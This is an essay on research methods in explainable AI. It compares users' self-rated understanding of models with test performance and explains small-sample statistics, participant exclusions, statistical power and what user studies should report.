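In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the information they want. They interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if a single fact about the applicant changed. When asked which factors had affected the current score most, all nine looked for the answer in the slope or shape of the curves. The curves can't show this, because they describe hypothetical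 changes.

Participants read the curves correctly when the curves contained the answer, but otherwise they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and rarely noticed that they had. This could explain how someone can feel that they understand an explanation and still be wrong.

In an online study with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes with a chatbot. One group saw only an explanation. A second group could also put questions to a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer them. A third group used a chatbot that also showed a different explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

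| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that points out limits | Chatbot that also adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each factor | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Comprehension improved greatly, but ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand didn't differ significantly between the groups. There are two reasons to be cautious about this apparently clear evidence against ratings.

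Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would have scored 60 percent, more than either group without a chatbot scored. Some of the improvement may come from people learning to choose that option more often. That can't explain all of it, because people also improved on the questions that the explanation did answer, by about 13 percentage points with the full chatbot.

The other reason is the wording of the rating. The statement was "this explanation is easy to understand", and all the groups rated the same kind of explanation. The picture could have been equally easy to read in every group, even if the chatbot had taught people what the picture left out. When Xuan and colleagues asked whether the chatbot had helped people understand, the full version got significantly higher ratings than the one that only pointed out limits. These ratings may have differed because the question was about the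 chatbot, which varied between groups.

### Ratings given after people see their results

Some ratings tracked individual performance in Shymanski and colleagues' study of pension decisions, although the study is often useful as a warning about satisfaction ratings. The researchers split 189 people equally into three groups, which received useful explanations, empty ones or none. After ten practice scenarios, participants faced ten test scenarios without explanations. Their average error was 2.52 years with the useful explanations, 3.05 with the empty ones and 2.87 with none.

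Ratings of the practice section, like ratings of the agent, didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. But people who rated the practice section more highly tended to make smaller errors in the test (r = −0.39), as did those who said the explanations had helped them more (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to error (r = −0.07).

Participants in the pension study saw their error and bonus payment after every test answer, and filled in the ratings afterwards. One statement they rated was that the practice section had prepared them well for the test, and participants who had just seen their errors accumulate would have reason to disagree. Baer and colleagues did not show participants their test results, so those participants had only the feedback from their practice predictions to base their ratings on. This may be one reason the correlations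 were higher in the pension study than in most of Baer and colleagues' conditions.

Difficulty ratings in the reconstruction task are closer to those in the pension study, because people can see whether they solved each problem. A good match between rated difficulty and performance therefore partly reflects people noticing how well they did, and is weaker evidence that they could have judged their understanding without that feedback.

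### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a bias they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write detailed explanations of how some of them worked and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the devices had shown people how much they didn't know.

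Chromik and colleagues tested for the same illusion with AI explanations in 2021, in a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107. Participants saw how much each factor had contributed to individual predictions and had to infer from these how the model behaved in general. Many generalised too readily from single cases. Participants' ratings of their own understanding dropped after a test, much as Rozenblit and Keil had found.

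A lower rating after a test doesn't prove that people overrated their understanding at first, because a difficult test can also discourage those who understood well. Researchers should check whether ratings fell most among the people who did worst. If everyone's rating fell by the same amount, the test probably made people more modest without making them better at judging their own understanding.

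Many studies have also tested how well readers judge their comprehension of texts. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on it. The researcher then calculates how closely each reader's ratings match that reader's own scores. A 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz, Golke and Wittwer found an average correlation of 0.24. This equals Baer and colleagues' highest overall correlation, but it measures something different, namely how well one person can tell which of several texts she understood best. That is similar to asking her which of several models she understood best, though she may find this easier with models if they differ more than the texts did.

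### Can everyone share the same illusion?

Ross and colleagues considered whether the students in their digit study only thought they understood the models. They gave three reasons to doubt this: people had similar feelings about the same pairs of models, gave similar labels to the dimensions of models they felt they understood, and improved most consistently with practice on the interpretable models.

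Agreement about which model makes sense has the same weakness as agreement on labels, because people can share a mistake. In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues, the explanations led all nine people to make the same error about the curves, and led seven to assume that the factors that needed to change in a counterfactual were the most important ones.

The improvement with practice is better evidence, because feeling that you understand a model doesn't by itself help you solve problems with it. Ross and colleagues compared the first two problems with the last two for shapes and curves, and the first three with the last three for digits. If people had only been getting used to the sliders and the screen, they should have improved on every model, but they sometimes got worse with the plain autoencoders.

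People may still have become better at searching, which would also help them most with the interpretable models. The records of slider movements could help settle this. In a new problem, people can't use the score to work out which way to move a slider until they have moved it. If they understand the slider, their first movement should usually be in the right direction, while people who are only searching should be right about half the time. People with a shared illusion would tend to make the same wrong movement.

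The students also rated their understanding of the plain autoencoder very low, which supports Ross and colleagues because it shows that the students didn't claim to understand everything. Even if people overestimate their understanding, a comparison of models can still be valid as long as they overestimate it by a similar amount for each. If everyone rates their understanding one point too high, a model that deserves a 2 gets a 3 and one that deserves a 4 gets a 5, so the order is still right. The comparison fails if people overestimate their understanding of one model much more than the others, for example because its pictures change smoothly and look tidy.

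### Ranking models

The seven models in the online digit study make it possible to check whether ratings put models in the right order. In this table, rank 1 goes to the model with the most problems solved and to the one that people found easiest:

| Model | Sliders | Share solved | Rank | Difficulty (1–7) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised | 5 | 0.73 | 1 | 3.40 | 1 |
| Semi-supervised | 10 | 0.71 | 2 | 4.40 | 2 |
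| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 3 | 5.00 | 3 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 4 | 5.67 | 6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5 | 0.40 | 5 | 5.87 | 7 |
| Plain autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 6 | 5.60 | 5 |
| Plain autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 7 | 5.27 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are. It uses the difference d between a model's two ranks and the number of models n:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

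The squared differences are 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 18. The rank correlation is therefore 1 − 108/336, or about 0.68. Since a higher rating means a harder task, the correlation between difficulty and the share solved is about −0.68.

The ratings put the three best models in the right order but largely reversed the other four. Average difficulty for those four differs by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with 15 people per model. Seven models are also very few for a correlation, since two unrelated rankings of seven would agree or disagree this strongly about one time in nine.

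The plain autoencoder with ten sliders may also look easier than it was, because Ross and colleagues excluded people who solved no problems. They kept 88 percent of participants for the semi-supervised model with ten sliders but 42 percent for the plain autoencoder with ten. They must have needed about 36 people to get 15 for the plain autoencoder, and the people they excluded didn't contribute to its rating of 5.27. Including them would probably have made the model look harder and brought the two orders closer together.

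Difficulty ratings therefore seem good enough to pick out a clearly better model, but not to rank several poor ones. These participants didn't rate their understanding, so this applies only to difficulty. The ten students did rate their understanding, and their ratings put three of the models in the same order as the online results, although two unrelated orders of three models would match by chance one time in six.

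### Why ratings can rank models but not people

People use rating scales differently. One person gives a 5 for anything she can manage and another never gives more than a 3, so their ratings can differ even when they understand a model equally well. Averaging over a group partly cancels out these habits, so average ratings can show a difference between two models even if individual ratings predict ability poorly.

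Suppose four people use model A and four others use model B. Each tries ten problems and rates their understanding from 1 to 5:

| Model | Problems solved by each person | Ratings by the same people | Average solved | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5, 3, 3, 5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 2, 2, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

The averages correctly favour model A. But within each model, the correlation between rating and problems solved is exactly zero, so the researcher can't tell from the ratings who understood A best. Pooling all eight people gives a correlation of 0.39, which comes entirely from the difference between the models and so isn't evidence that people can judge their own understanding.

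Baer and colleagues' results resemble this example. Claims of understanding fell from 59 to 40 to 37 percent as accuracy fell from 0.690 to 0.544 to 0.525, so the claims ranked the groups correctly even though individual ratings were not very informative. The pattern was reversed in the pension study, where some ratings were related to how well individuals did but didn't distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. One reason may be that the explanations had a small effect on errors compared with the large differences between people.

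Having each participant use several models removes much of the problem with rating habits. It doesn't help when participants can't tell which model they understood better, and the research on texts suggests that people often find such comparisons hard.

### Performance or experience

Some researchers conclude that only performance should count. Shymanski and colleagues argue against relying on ratings without an objective measure. Buçinca and colleagues go further and recommend measuring how well people and the AI perform together on the real task. The argument is strongest where mistakes can cause serious harm, since a doctor's confidence in an explanation doesn't help her patients if the diagnosis is wrong.

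However, people can perform well without understanding anything, for instance by copying an AI that is usually right. Ross and colleagues therefore object to Buçinca and colleagues' approach, arguing that performance on a practical task has no definite connection to understanding. They add that researchers can rarely study the real task, so the performance they measure is usually a substitute too. The participants who predicted accurately but named the wrong rule support the view that performance and understanding can differ, as do the house-price estimates that improved although predictions of the AI did not.

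Ratings can be useful even if they don't predict performance, because people may stop using a model they find confusing or unpleasant, and a test score wouldn't reveal this. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people were given an explanation of the importance of factors. Telling them what it couldn't show improved their comprehension, but they rated the explanation as less detailed, a drawback that test scores alone wouldn't have shown. Adding a second explanation removed this drawback.

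Whether to rely on test performance or ratings depends on what a paper claims. A claim that people understood a model calls for a test, which should require knowledge of the model and not just a good final answer. If the claim is that people found the model clear or tiring, their ratings are the evidence, and poor performance doesn't refute them.

### Checking the ratings in a study

A researcher with three slider models and ten participants could check the ratings as follows.

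1. Before collecting data, write down whether the ratings are supposed to compare models or people. If the aim is to choose a model, it isn't necessary to show that individual ratings predict individual scores.
2. Prepare a short test for each model with new pictures and no score on the screen. Show a starting picture and an altered one, and ask which slider made the change and in which direction. With five sliders and two directions, a guess is right 10 percent of the time. Include a few changes that no slider can make, with the option "none of these", so that people can show that they know the model's limits. Don't make "none of these" correct so often that people could pass by always choosing it.
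3. Ask people to rate their understanding before the test, and again afterwards. Don't tell them their results until they have given the second rating.
4. Compare the order of the models within each participant. Suppose someone answers 2, 5 and 7 of the 8 questions correctly for models A, B and C, and rates her understanding before the test as 2, 4 and 3. Her ratings agree with her scores on A and B and on A and C, but not on B and C, so two of the three pairs match. Over ten participants there are 30 pairs, of which about half would match by chance. Report tied ratings or scores separately.
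5. To find out whether the ratings rank people, calculate the correlation separately for each model. First compare the standard deviation of the scores with the one expected from guessing. If they are about the same, the test can't show whether the ratings work.
6. Count how many of the people who claimed to understand a model passed its test, using a pass mark chosen in advance. If seven of ten say they understood and four of those seven pass, three claims were unfounded. Averages and correlations can hide this, because everyone may be overconfident to the same degree.
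7. Look at the records for people whose rating and score disagree. Someone with a high rating and a low score may have misunderstood one slider, or may have misread the test. Someone with a low rating and a high score may simply be modest, or may have found a way to pass without understanding.

If the ratings rank the models in the same order as task performance does, but don't rank the people that way, the researcher can use the average ratings to support a choice of model, but shouldn't use one person's rating to decide whether that person is ready to work with it. If the ratings match neither order, the paper can still report them as a description of how people felt about the models.

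## Drawing conclusions from five to fifteen participants

When five people rate a model, one person's answer can decide whether a difference looks convincing. The understanding ratings in Ross and colleagues' digit study show how much a reader can work out from such a result and how easily the result could have been different.

### One result from five students

Five students used the digit models with five sliders and rated their agreement with "I understood what many of the dimensions meant" from 1 to 5. The semi-supervised model averaged 3.6 and the plain autoencoder 1.4. Ross and colleagues compared them with a paired t-test, which uses the difference between each person's two ratings:

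t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of people)

The reported result was t(4) = 11.0 and p = 0.0004. The 4 is the degrees of freedom, which in a paired test is the number of people minus one. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the models did not differ on average.

The paper gives averages and standard deviations, but these are enough to work out the individual ratings. Five whole numbers that average 3.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.5 can only be 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The ratings of the plain autoencoder must be 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. There are three possible patterns of differences, depending on who gave which rating. They produce t-values of 4.5, 5.9 and 11.0, so the reported value identifies the right one:

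| Student | Semi-supervised | Plain autoencoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The average difference is 2.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.447. The standard error is 0.447 / √5 = 0.2, so the t statistic is 2.2 / 0.2 = 11. For five people, the 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.776 standard errors either side of the average, from about 1.6 to 2.8 points.

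That interval is surprisingly narrow for five people, partly because the scale allows only whole numbers. If student C had given the semi-supervised model a 3, all five differences would be 2. The standard deviation and the width of the interval would then be zero, wrongly implying that five people had measured the difference exactly. If student E had instead given both models a 3, the differences would be 2, 2, 3, 2 and 0, the interval would run from 0.4 to 3.2, and p would be 0.02. Because one student's ratings can change the interval this much, the direction of the result is much more believable than its precision.

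### Two stricter standards

A t-test assumes that the differences come from a bell-shaped distribution, and five differences (four 2s and a 3) are too few to check that. An exact sign test needs only the direction of each difference. If neither model were easier to understand, each student would be equally likely to favour either one, and all five would favour the semi-supervised model with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the differences by size, but with five people its two-sided p-value can't be below 0.0625 either.

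The smallest possible two-sided p-value for n people is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five people, 0.031 for six, 0.002 for ten and 0.00006 for fifteen. A two-sided test of this kind with five people can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if they all agree. A one-sided test would give 0.031, but researchers have to choose it before seeing the data.

An exact test can reach a smaller p-value when participants rank three models instead of two. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so if five people ranked them at random, the probability that all five would agree is 1 in 6⁴, or about 0.0008. Such agreement would be good evidence that the models differ somehow, though not that any particular pair does.

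The result's p-value of 0.0004 is also above the threshold that Ross and colleagues set, which was about 0.00011. They ran 435 tests across their studies. If no real differences existed, about 22 of these would still have p-values below 0.05. To guard against this, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests.

The students may still have understood one model better than the other. The Bonferroni correction is strict when many tests overlap, as these do, because the same people supplied several related measures. If the researchers had announced in advance that they would mainly compare understanding among the three five-slider models, they would have had three pairs to test and a threshold of about 0.017, which the t-test would easily have met. Researchers should therefore decide which tests belong together before they see any results. Ross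 and colleagues acknowledged that differences in the students' ratings were not always significant with groups of five.

### Comparing five sliders with ten

The semi-supervised model's average rating fell from 3.6 with five sliders to 2.4 with ten, and Ross and colleagues reported t(4) = 6 and p = 0.004 for the drop. But the two ratings came from different people, because odd-numbered participants had five sliders and even-numbered participants had ten. A standard t-test for two separate groups of five has 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom, not 4.

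The analysis may have paired each person in one group with someone in the other. The ten-slider ratings must have been 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and they can be paired with the five-slider ratings so that the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which gives exactly t = 6. Such a pairing would be arbitrary because the people in each pair have no connection to each other. Alternatively, the test may have compared the ten-slider semi-supervised model with the ten-slider plain autoencoder, which the same five people rated. That would be a valid paired test, but it would not test whether understanding fell.

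Here is the comparison for independent groups:

1. Each group has a variance of 0.3.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3/5 + 0.3/5) ≈ 0.346.
3. The difference is 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2, so t(8) = 1.2 / 0.346 ≈ 3.46 and p ≈ 0.009.
4. The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from about 0.4 to 2.0 points.

There are 252 ways to divide the ten ratings into two groups of five, and 12 of them separate the groups at least as much as the real division, so an exact rank test gives p = 12/252 ≈ 0.048. The ratings probably did fall, but the evidence is much weaker than p = 0.004 suggests.

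### Which differences a small study can find

Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 percent. The table shows the smallest real difference in difficulty that a t-test would find with that power, using a threshold of 0.05:

| People rating each model | Same people rate both models | Different people rate each model |
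|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 15 | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |

These figures assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, which is typical of the online digit study. Those in the middle column also assume a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two ratings. For a scale with a different spread, the equivalent figures are about 1.7, 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations of the differences in the middle column, and about 2.0, 1.3 and 1.1 standard deviations of the ratings in the right-hand column.

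Researchers can detect smaller differences with half as many people if the same people rate both models, instead of separate groups rating one each. The advantage grows when people who rate one model highly also tend to rate the other highly. With five people and a correlation of 0.9 between their ratings of the two models, the smallest detectable difference would fall from 2.5 points to about 1.1.

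In the online digit study, InfoGAN and the β-TCVAE differed by 0.67 points in difficulty. If that were the real difference, a study with fifteen people per model would detect it about 22 percent of the time, and reaching 80 percent would take about 80 people per model. A non-significant result with fifteen people per model is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally difficult.

Correcting the significance threshold to 0.00011 raises the smallest difference that fifteen people per model could reliably detect from 1.6 points to about 3.0. The five-slider semi-supervised model and the plain autoencoder differed by 2.2 points (p = 0.001), a large difference that still missed the corrected threshold.

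A significant difference found in a small study is probably an overestimate. Suppose the real difference between two models is 0.75 points, and five people rate both. If their differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average has to exceed 2.776 × 1.5 / √5 ≈ 1.9 points to be significant, which is two and a half times the real difference. In some samples, the differences will vary less by chance and a smaller average will be significant, but most significant results will still be too high. The study would get a significant result only about one time in seven.

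This can also make the next study too small. A researcher who assumes the 1.9-point difference is accurate will calculate that a follow-up needs only eight people, but detecting the real difference of 0.75 points would take 34.

### Intervals for small counts

Researchers often report counts from think-aloud studies without any measure of uncertainty. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, is easy to obtain from statistical software:

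| Count | Percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0–52% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 1–72% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28–99% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 56–99.7% |
| 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |

None of the ten students in the digit study said the plain autoencoder was comprehensible. If 31 percent of similar students would say so, the chance of finding none among ten would be 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5 percent. The data therefore can't rule out that nearly a third of such students would find it comprehensible. Nine of the ten found the semi-supervised model the easiest to understand, which is consistent with anything from a small majority to almost all similar students finding it the easiest.

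With only five participants, the confidence intervals for label coverage of 20 and 80 percent overlap widely. If the same people labelled both models, it is better to count how many of them labelled more dimensions in one model than in the other. It would be wrong to calculate an interval by treating the five people's 25 label boxes as independent answers, because a person who fills in one box is more likely to fill in the others.

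Missing answers can also change the conclusion. Eight of the ten students said the β-TCVAE was more comprehensible than the plain autoencoder. If the other two thought the opposite, a sign test gives p = 0.11. If they expressed no preference, the test uses only the eight who did and gives p = 0.008. Ross and colleagues reported only the eight, so a reader can't tell which calculation is right.

### Averaging several raters

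Single ratings are unreliable, but averages of several ratings are less so. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from r, the reliability of one person's rating:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose people rate how clear each slider is, and r is 0.3, meaning that 30 percent of the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between the sliders and the rest from raters' habits, misunderstandings and chance. With five raters, the reliability of the average is 5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.68, so the slider averages from a second group of five similar people would correlate with the first group's at about 0.68. Reliability rises to 0.81 with ten raters and 0.87 with fifteen.

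A small study can't establish whether 0.3 was the right starting point. If five people rate each of five sliders and the estimate of r is 0.3, its 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.84. The reliability of the five-person average could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. Reporting only the estimate of 0.68 would make it look much more certain than it is.

The formula also assumes that additional raters are like the existing ones and make independent errors, so it doesn't account for mistakes that all raters share. It doesn't apply directly to categories, such as those Mahner and colleagues used for vision dimensions. When the raters of those dimensions were split into halves, the two halves chose the same majority category in a median of 57 percent of splits.

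It is tempting to make up for having few people by having them rate many dimensions. Suppose people's general generosity has a standard deviation of 1 point, and their ratings of particular sliders vary around it by another point. The standard error of a model's overall average is then:

√(1 / people + 1 / (people × sliders))

| People | Sliders rated by each | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
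| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.33 |

Adding five people improves the estimate considerably, while collecting ten times as many ratings from the same five people hardly improves it. A researcher who treats the first 50 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.2, less than half the correct value. Having the same people rate two models cancels out differences in how generously they rate overall, but some people may like one model more than others do, and only recruiting more people can show how common that preference is.

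Testing 100 dimensions instead of 10 does give researchers more evidence about the sliders that a type of model tends to produce. If the conclusions are meant to apply to new people and new sliders, the analysis has to account for variation among both.

### Who is left in the sample

Small groups are especially vulnerable to exclusions. Ross and colleagues left people who solved no problems out of their online digit results. The table estimates how much this changed the results for the two models with ten sliders:

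| | Plain autoencoder | Semi-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| People kept | 42% | 88% |
| Median problems solved by those kept | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Share of problems solved by those kept | 35% | 71% |
| Estimated share solved, including those excluded | 15% | 62% |
| Average difficulty rated by those kept | 5.27 | 4.40 |
| Average difficulty if those excluded had all chosen 7 | 6.3 | 4.7 |

The estimates assume that the researchers excluded nobody for other reasons. Including these people widens the gap in problems solved from 36 to 47 percentage points.

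The last row shows that the exclusions were large enough to change the ranking, though it is an extreme case because not everyone who failed would have chosen 7. The published totals imply that the study kept an average of about 73 percent of participants for the other five models. If everyone excluded from those models had also chosen 7, the five-slider plain autoencoder would rise from 5.60 to about 6.0 and the variational autoencoder from 5.87 to about 6.2. The ten-slider plain autoencoder would then be the hardest.

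Some of the people the researchers excluded had never noticed the digit buttons, which was a sensible reason to exclude them. However, whether someone solves a problem depends on the model as well as the person, so excluding people who fail makes hard models look easier. Researchers can avoid this by testing people's understanding of the instructions before showing them their model. Baer and colleagues screened people this way before assigning them to a condition.

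The study of shapes and curves also screened participants differently in each task. In the single-dimension task, Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who got the practice questions wrong. They kept 91 percent of those who saw exemplars and 71 percent of those who saw traversals. In the reconstruction task, participants had to solve the practice problems before they could continue. Some of the differences between tasks could therefore reflect who got through the practice.

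Readers can't detect such problems from one overall exclusion rate. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, 73 of 87 participants remained after exclusions, and the supplement lists how many people each criterion excluded. A study that compares models should also give these numbers for each model and repeat the main analysis with everyone included.

### Who joined in the first place

Ross and colleagues recruited the students in both think-aloud studies from computer science mailing lists at one academic institution. All were aged 18 to 34, and seven of the ten in the digit study were graduate students. They were probably more comfortable than most people with the idea that a picture can have numerical dimensions. They may also share vocabulary that not everyone would think of, such as "LR Skew" and "ccw", which would raise label agreement.

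The online participants were more varied, although about 80 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. The order of the models was similar in both groups, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on a background in computer science. But only the students rated their understanding and supplied the published labels, so this evidence doesn't apply to those measures.

Such recruitment is common. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that many of the studies it reviewed used college students. *Multimodal Data Comprehension* (2026) recruited its eight think-aloud participants through mailing lists, professional networks, community outreach and personal referrals. All had a university degree and some familiarity with visualization.

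Researchers often don't ask about participants' technical knowledge. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found 152 that presented their participants as ordinary users. Of these, 107 showed no sign that the researchers had asked about or considered participants' technical background. Most of the 107 still drew conclusions about people or users in general.

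### How many people other studies use

Samples of five to fifteen are at the low end but not rare. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies with 3 to 680 participants. The average was 95, but the standard deviation was 126, so a few very large studies probably raised the average. Two thirds of the studies had fewer than 100 participants. In healthcare, where specialists are hard to recruit, the average was 34.5 across the 82 studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*.

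*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Caine, which found that studies at the CHI conference had a median of 20 participants and that a quarter had more than 46. Ross and colleagues' online studies, with 90 and 105 people, were large by this standard, but each model in the digit study had only fifteen participants.

Researchers sometimes justify a sample size by citing such figures. *Multimodal Data Comprehension* describes its average of 14 responses per condition as fitting the common sample size in the field. But a common size can still be too small for a particular question. A power calculation estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of the size that matters. Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 53 people in each of six groups to detect what statisticians call a medium-sized effect.

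Peters and Carman found no justification for the sample size in 194 of the 220 papers they reviewed, including all 27 purely qualitative ones. A power calculation makes little sense for a purely qualitative study, but researchers can report saturation, the point at which new participants stop adding new ideas. For a slider study, they could report that the last three participants mentioned no new kind of confusion.

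### Are five people ever enough?

Usability researchers have a well-known rule that five users are enough. It goes back to work by Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer in 1993 on how many problems in a design a test will reveal. If each user has a probability L of running into a problem, the expected share of problems that n users will find is:

share found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer found that one user uncovers an average of 31 percent of the usability problems (L = 0.31) across a set of projects, so five users would find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent. Nielsen recommended testing with five people, fixing the problems they found and testing again with another five.

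The five-user rule is for finding problems, not for measuring how common they are or comparing two designs. It works less well for problems that few people encounter. If each user has a 5 percent chance of encountering a problem, five users have only a 23 percent chance of finding it. The results also depend on who the five are. When Laura Faulkner repeatedly drew groups of five from 60 users in a 2003 study, the average group found about 85 percent of the known problems, but one found only 55 percent.

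Five people are a reasonable number for a pilot of a slider study. They would probably have revealed that participants lacked practice with the digit buttons, or that the agreement percentage was misleading. The rule does not justify comparing average ratings.

Some statisticians defend significance tests with very few people. de Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated t-tests with two to five people per group, including groups with unequal sizes, unequal variances or a skewed distribution. The false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5 percent in most cases. However, the tests had adequate power only for very large effects. de Winter saw no objection in principle to a t-test with as few as two people, and concluded that paired tests are feasible when the paired values correlate strongly. He also warned about the credibility of findings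 from small samples.

Critics doubt that real data meet the assumptions of routine tests. *Data Analyses When Sample Sizes Are Small* argues that outliers, skewed distributions and unequal variances can make these tests produce too many false positives, miss real differences, or both. Ratings near the end of a scale often have these features. For the shapes, nearly everyone gave the plain autoencoder the maximum difficulty rating, so its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 1.60 for the purpose-built model.

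According to the healthcare review, samples of 16 or fewer are too small for meaningful conclusions from a purely quantitative study. The review recommends a thorough qualitative study when users are hard to find. It counted 21 quantitative studies of that size, and only six acknowledged the sample as a limitation.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. De Winter's simulations show that a t-test on a tiny sample can keep false positives under control, but such a test can still miss most moderate differences. The healthcare review's cut-off seems too strict for paired comparisons of very different models, where even ten people can be informative. But its advice is good when the alternative is to report a few averages from five people and discard their comments.

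### Choosing a test

The choice of test matters most when the sample is small. Researchers usually analyse ratings in one of three ways.

| Method | What it uses | Result for the five students | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The size of each difference | 2.2 points, p = 0.0004 | Treats all steps on the scale as equal |
| Sign or signed-rank test | The direction of each difference, or the order of their sizes as well | p = 0.0625 | Can't reach 0.05 with five people |
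| Ordinal model | The probability of each answer | No finite estimate | Needs more data |

A t-test treats the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Participants may not see these steps as equal, and the error can matter when two models' ratings fall in different parts of the scale. The advantage of the t-test is that its result is in scale points, which readers can easily interpret.

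Unlike the sign test, the signed-rank test makes an assumption about the size of the steps between ratings, because it has to rank a change from 1 to 3 against a change from 4 to 5. Both tests lose information when many differences are tied, which is common with five-point scales. Rank tests don't solve the problem of a small sample, and the researcher has to calculate any estimate of the difference separately. Running an ordinary t-test on ranked ratings is not a safe compromise, because de Winter found that its false positive rate departed from 5 percent.

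An ordinal model treats answers as ordered categories. It assumes that each person has an underlying level of perceived understanding, and estimates the thresholds at which people move from one answer to the next:

log odds of answering k or lower = threshold k − effect of the model − effect of the person

The model's thresholds can be unevenly spaced, so it doesn't assume equal steps between ratings. It also includes an effect for each person, which allows for generous and harsh raters. In principle, the model suits rating data better, and it can prevent errors that come from treating ratings as exact measurements.

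However, an ordinal model has several thresholds to estimate, and five people provide very little information about them. The five students gave the semi-supervised model only 3s and 4s and the plain autoencoder only 1s and 2s. Because these ratings don't overlap, a larger estimated difference always improves the ordinal model's fit, so the estimate grows without limit. A Bayesian version would give a finite estimate by combining the data with prior assumptions about plausible differences, but with five people, those assumptions would largely determine its size.

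When five people each rate two models, it is probably best to report all ten ratings, the average difference with a t-based interval, and an exact test. If the interval and the test disagree, the researcher shouldn't pick the more impressive result. With fifteen people, ordinal regression becomes more practical, especially if each person rates several models, though the researcher may have to combine rating categories that few people chose.

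### What a small study should report

A small study has so little data that it can publish nearly all of it. Readers can then check the analysis and combine the results with those of other studies. A useful report would include:

- every rating, with an anonymous code that links one person's answers
- the average difference between models and its interval, including when the result isn't significant
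- whether the same people or different people rated the models, with degrees of freedom that match
- how many tests the researchers ran, and which they planned before seeing the data
- the numerator and denominator of every percentage, such as "4 of 5" and not just "80 percent"
- how many people started, finished and were left after each exclusion, for each model
- where the participants came from, and what they already knew about machine learning
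- the reason for the sample size, even if it was simply that no one else was available.

If researchers want to claim that two models are equally understandable, they need to say how large a difference they would still consider negligible. Baer and colleagues set this limit in advance and tested whether they could rule out a larger difference. A study with five participants will rarely have enough data to do this.

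A conclusion's wording should match the sample. Peters and Carman suggest using the past tense and referring to participants, because "users understand this model better" makes a claim about people who weren't tested. For the five students, a fair version might be: "All five computer science students rated their understanding of the semi-supervised model 2 or 3 points higher than their understanding of the plain autoencoder, on a scale from 1 to 5."
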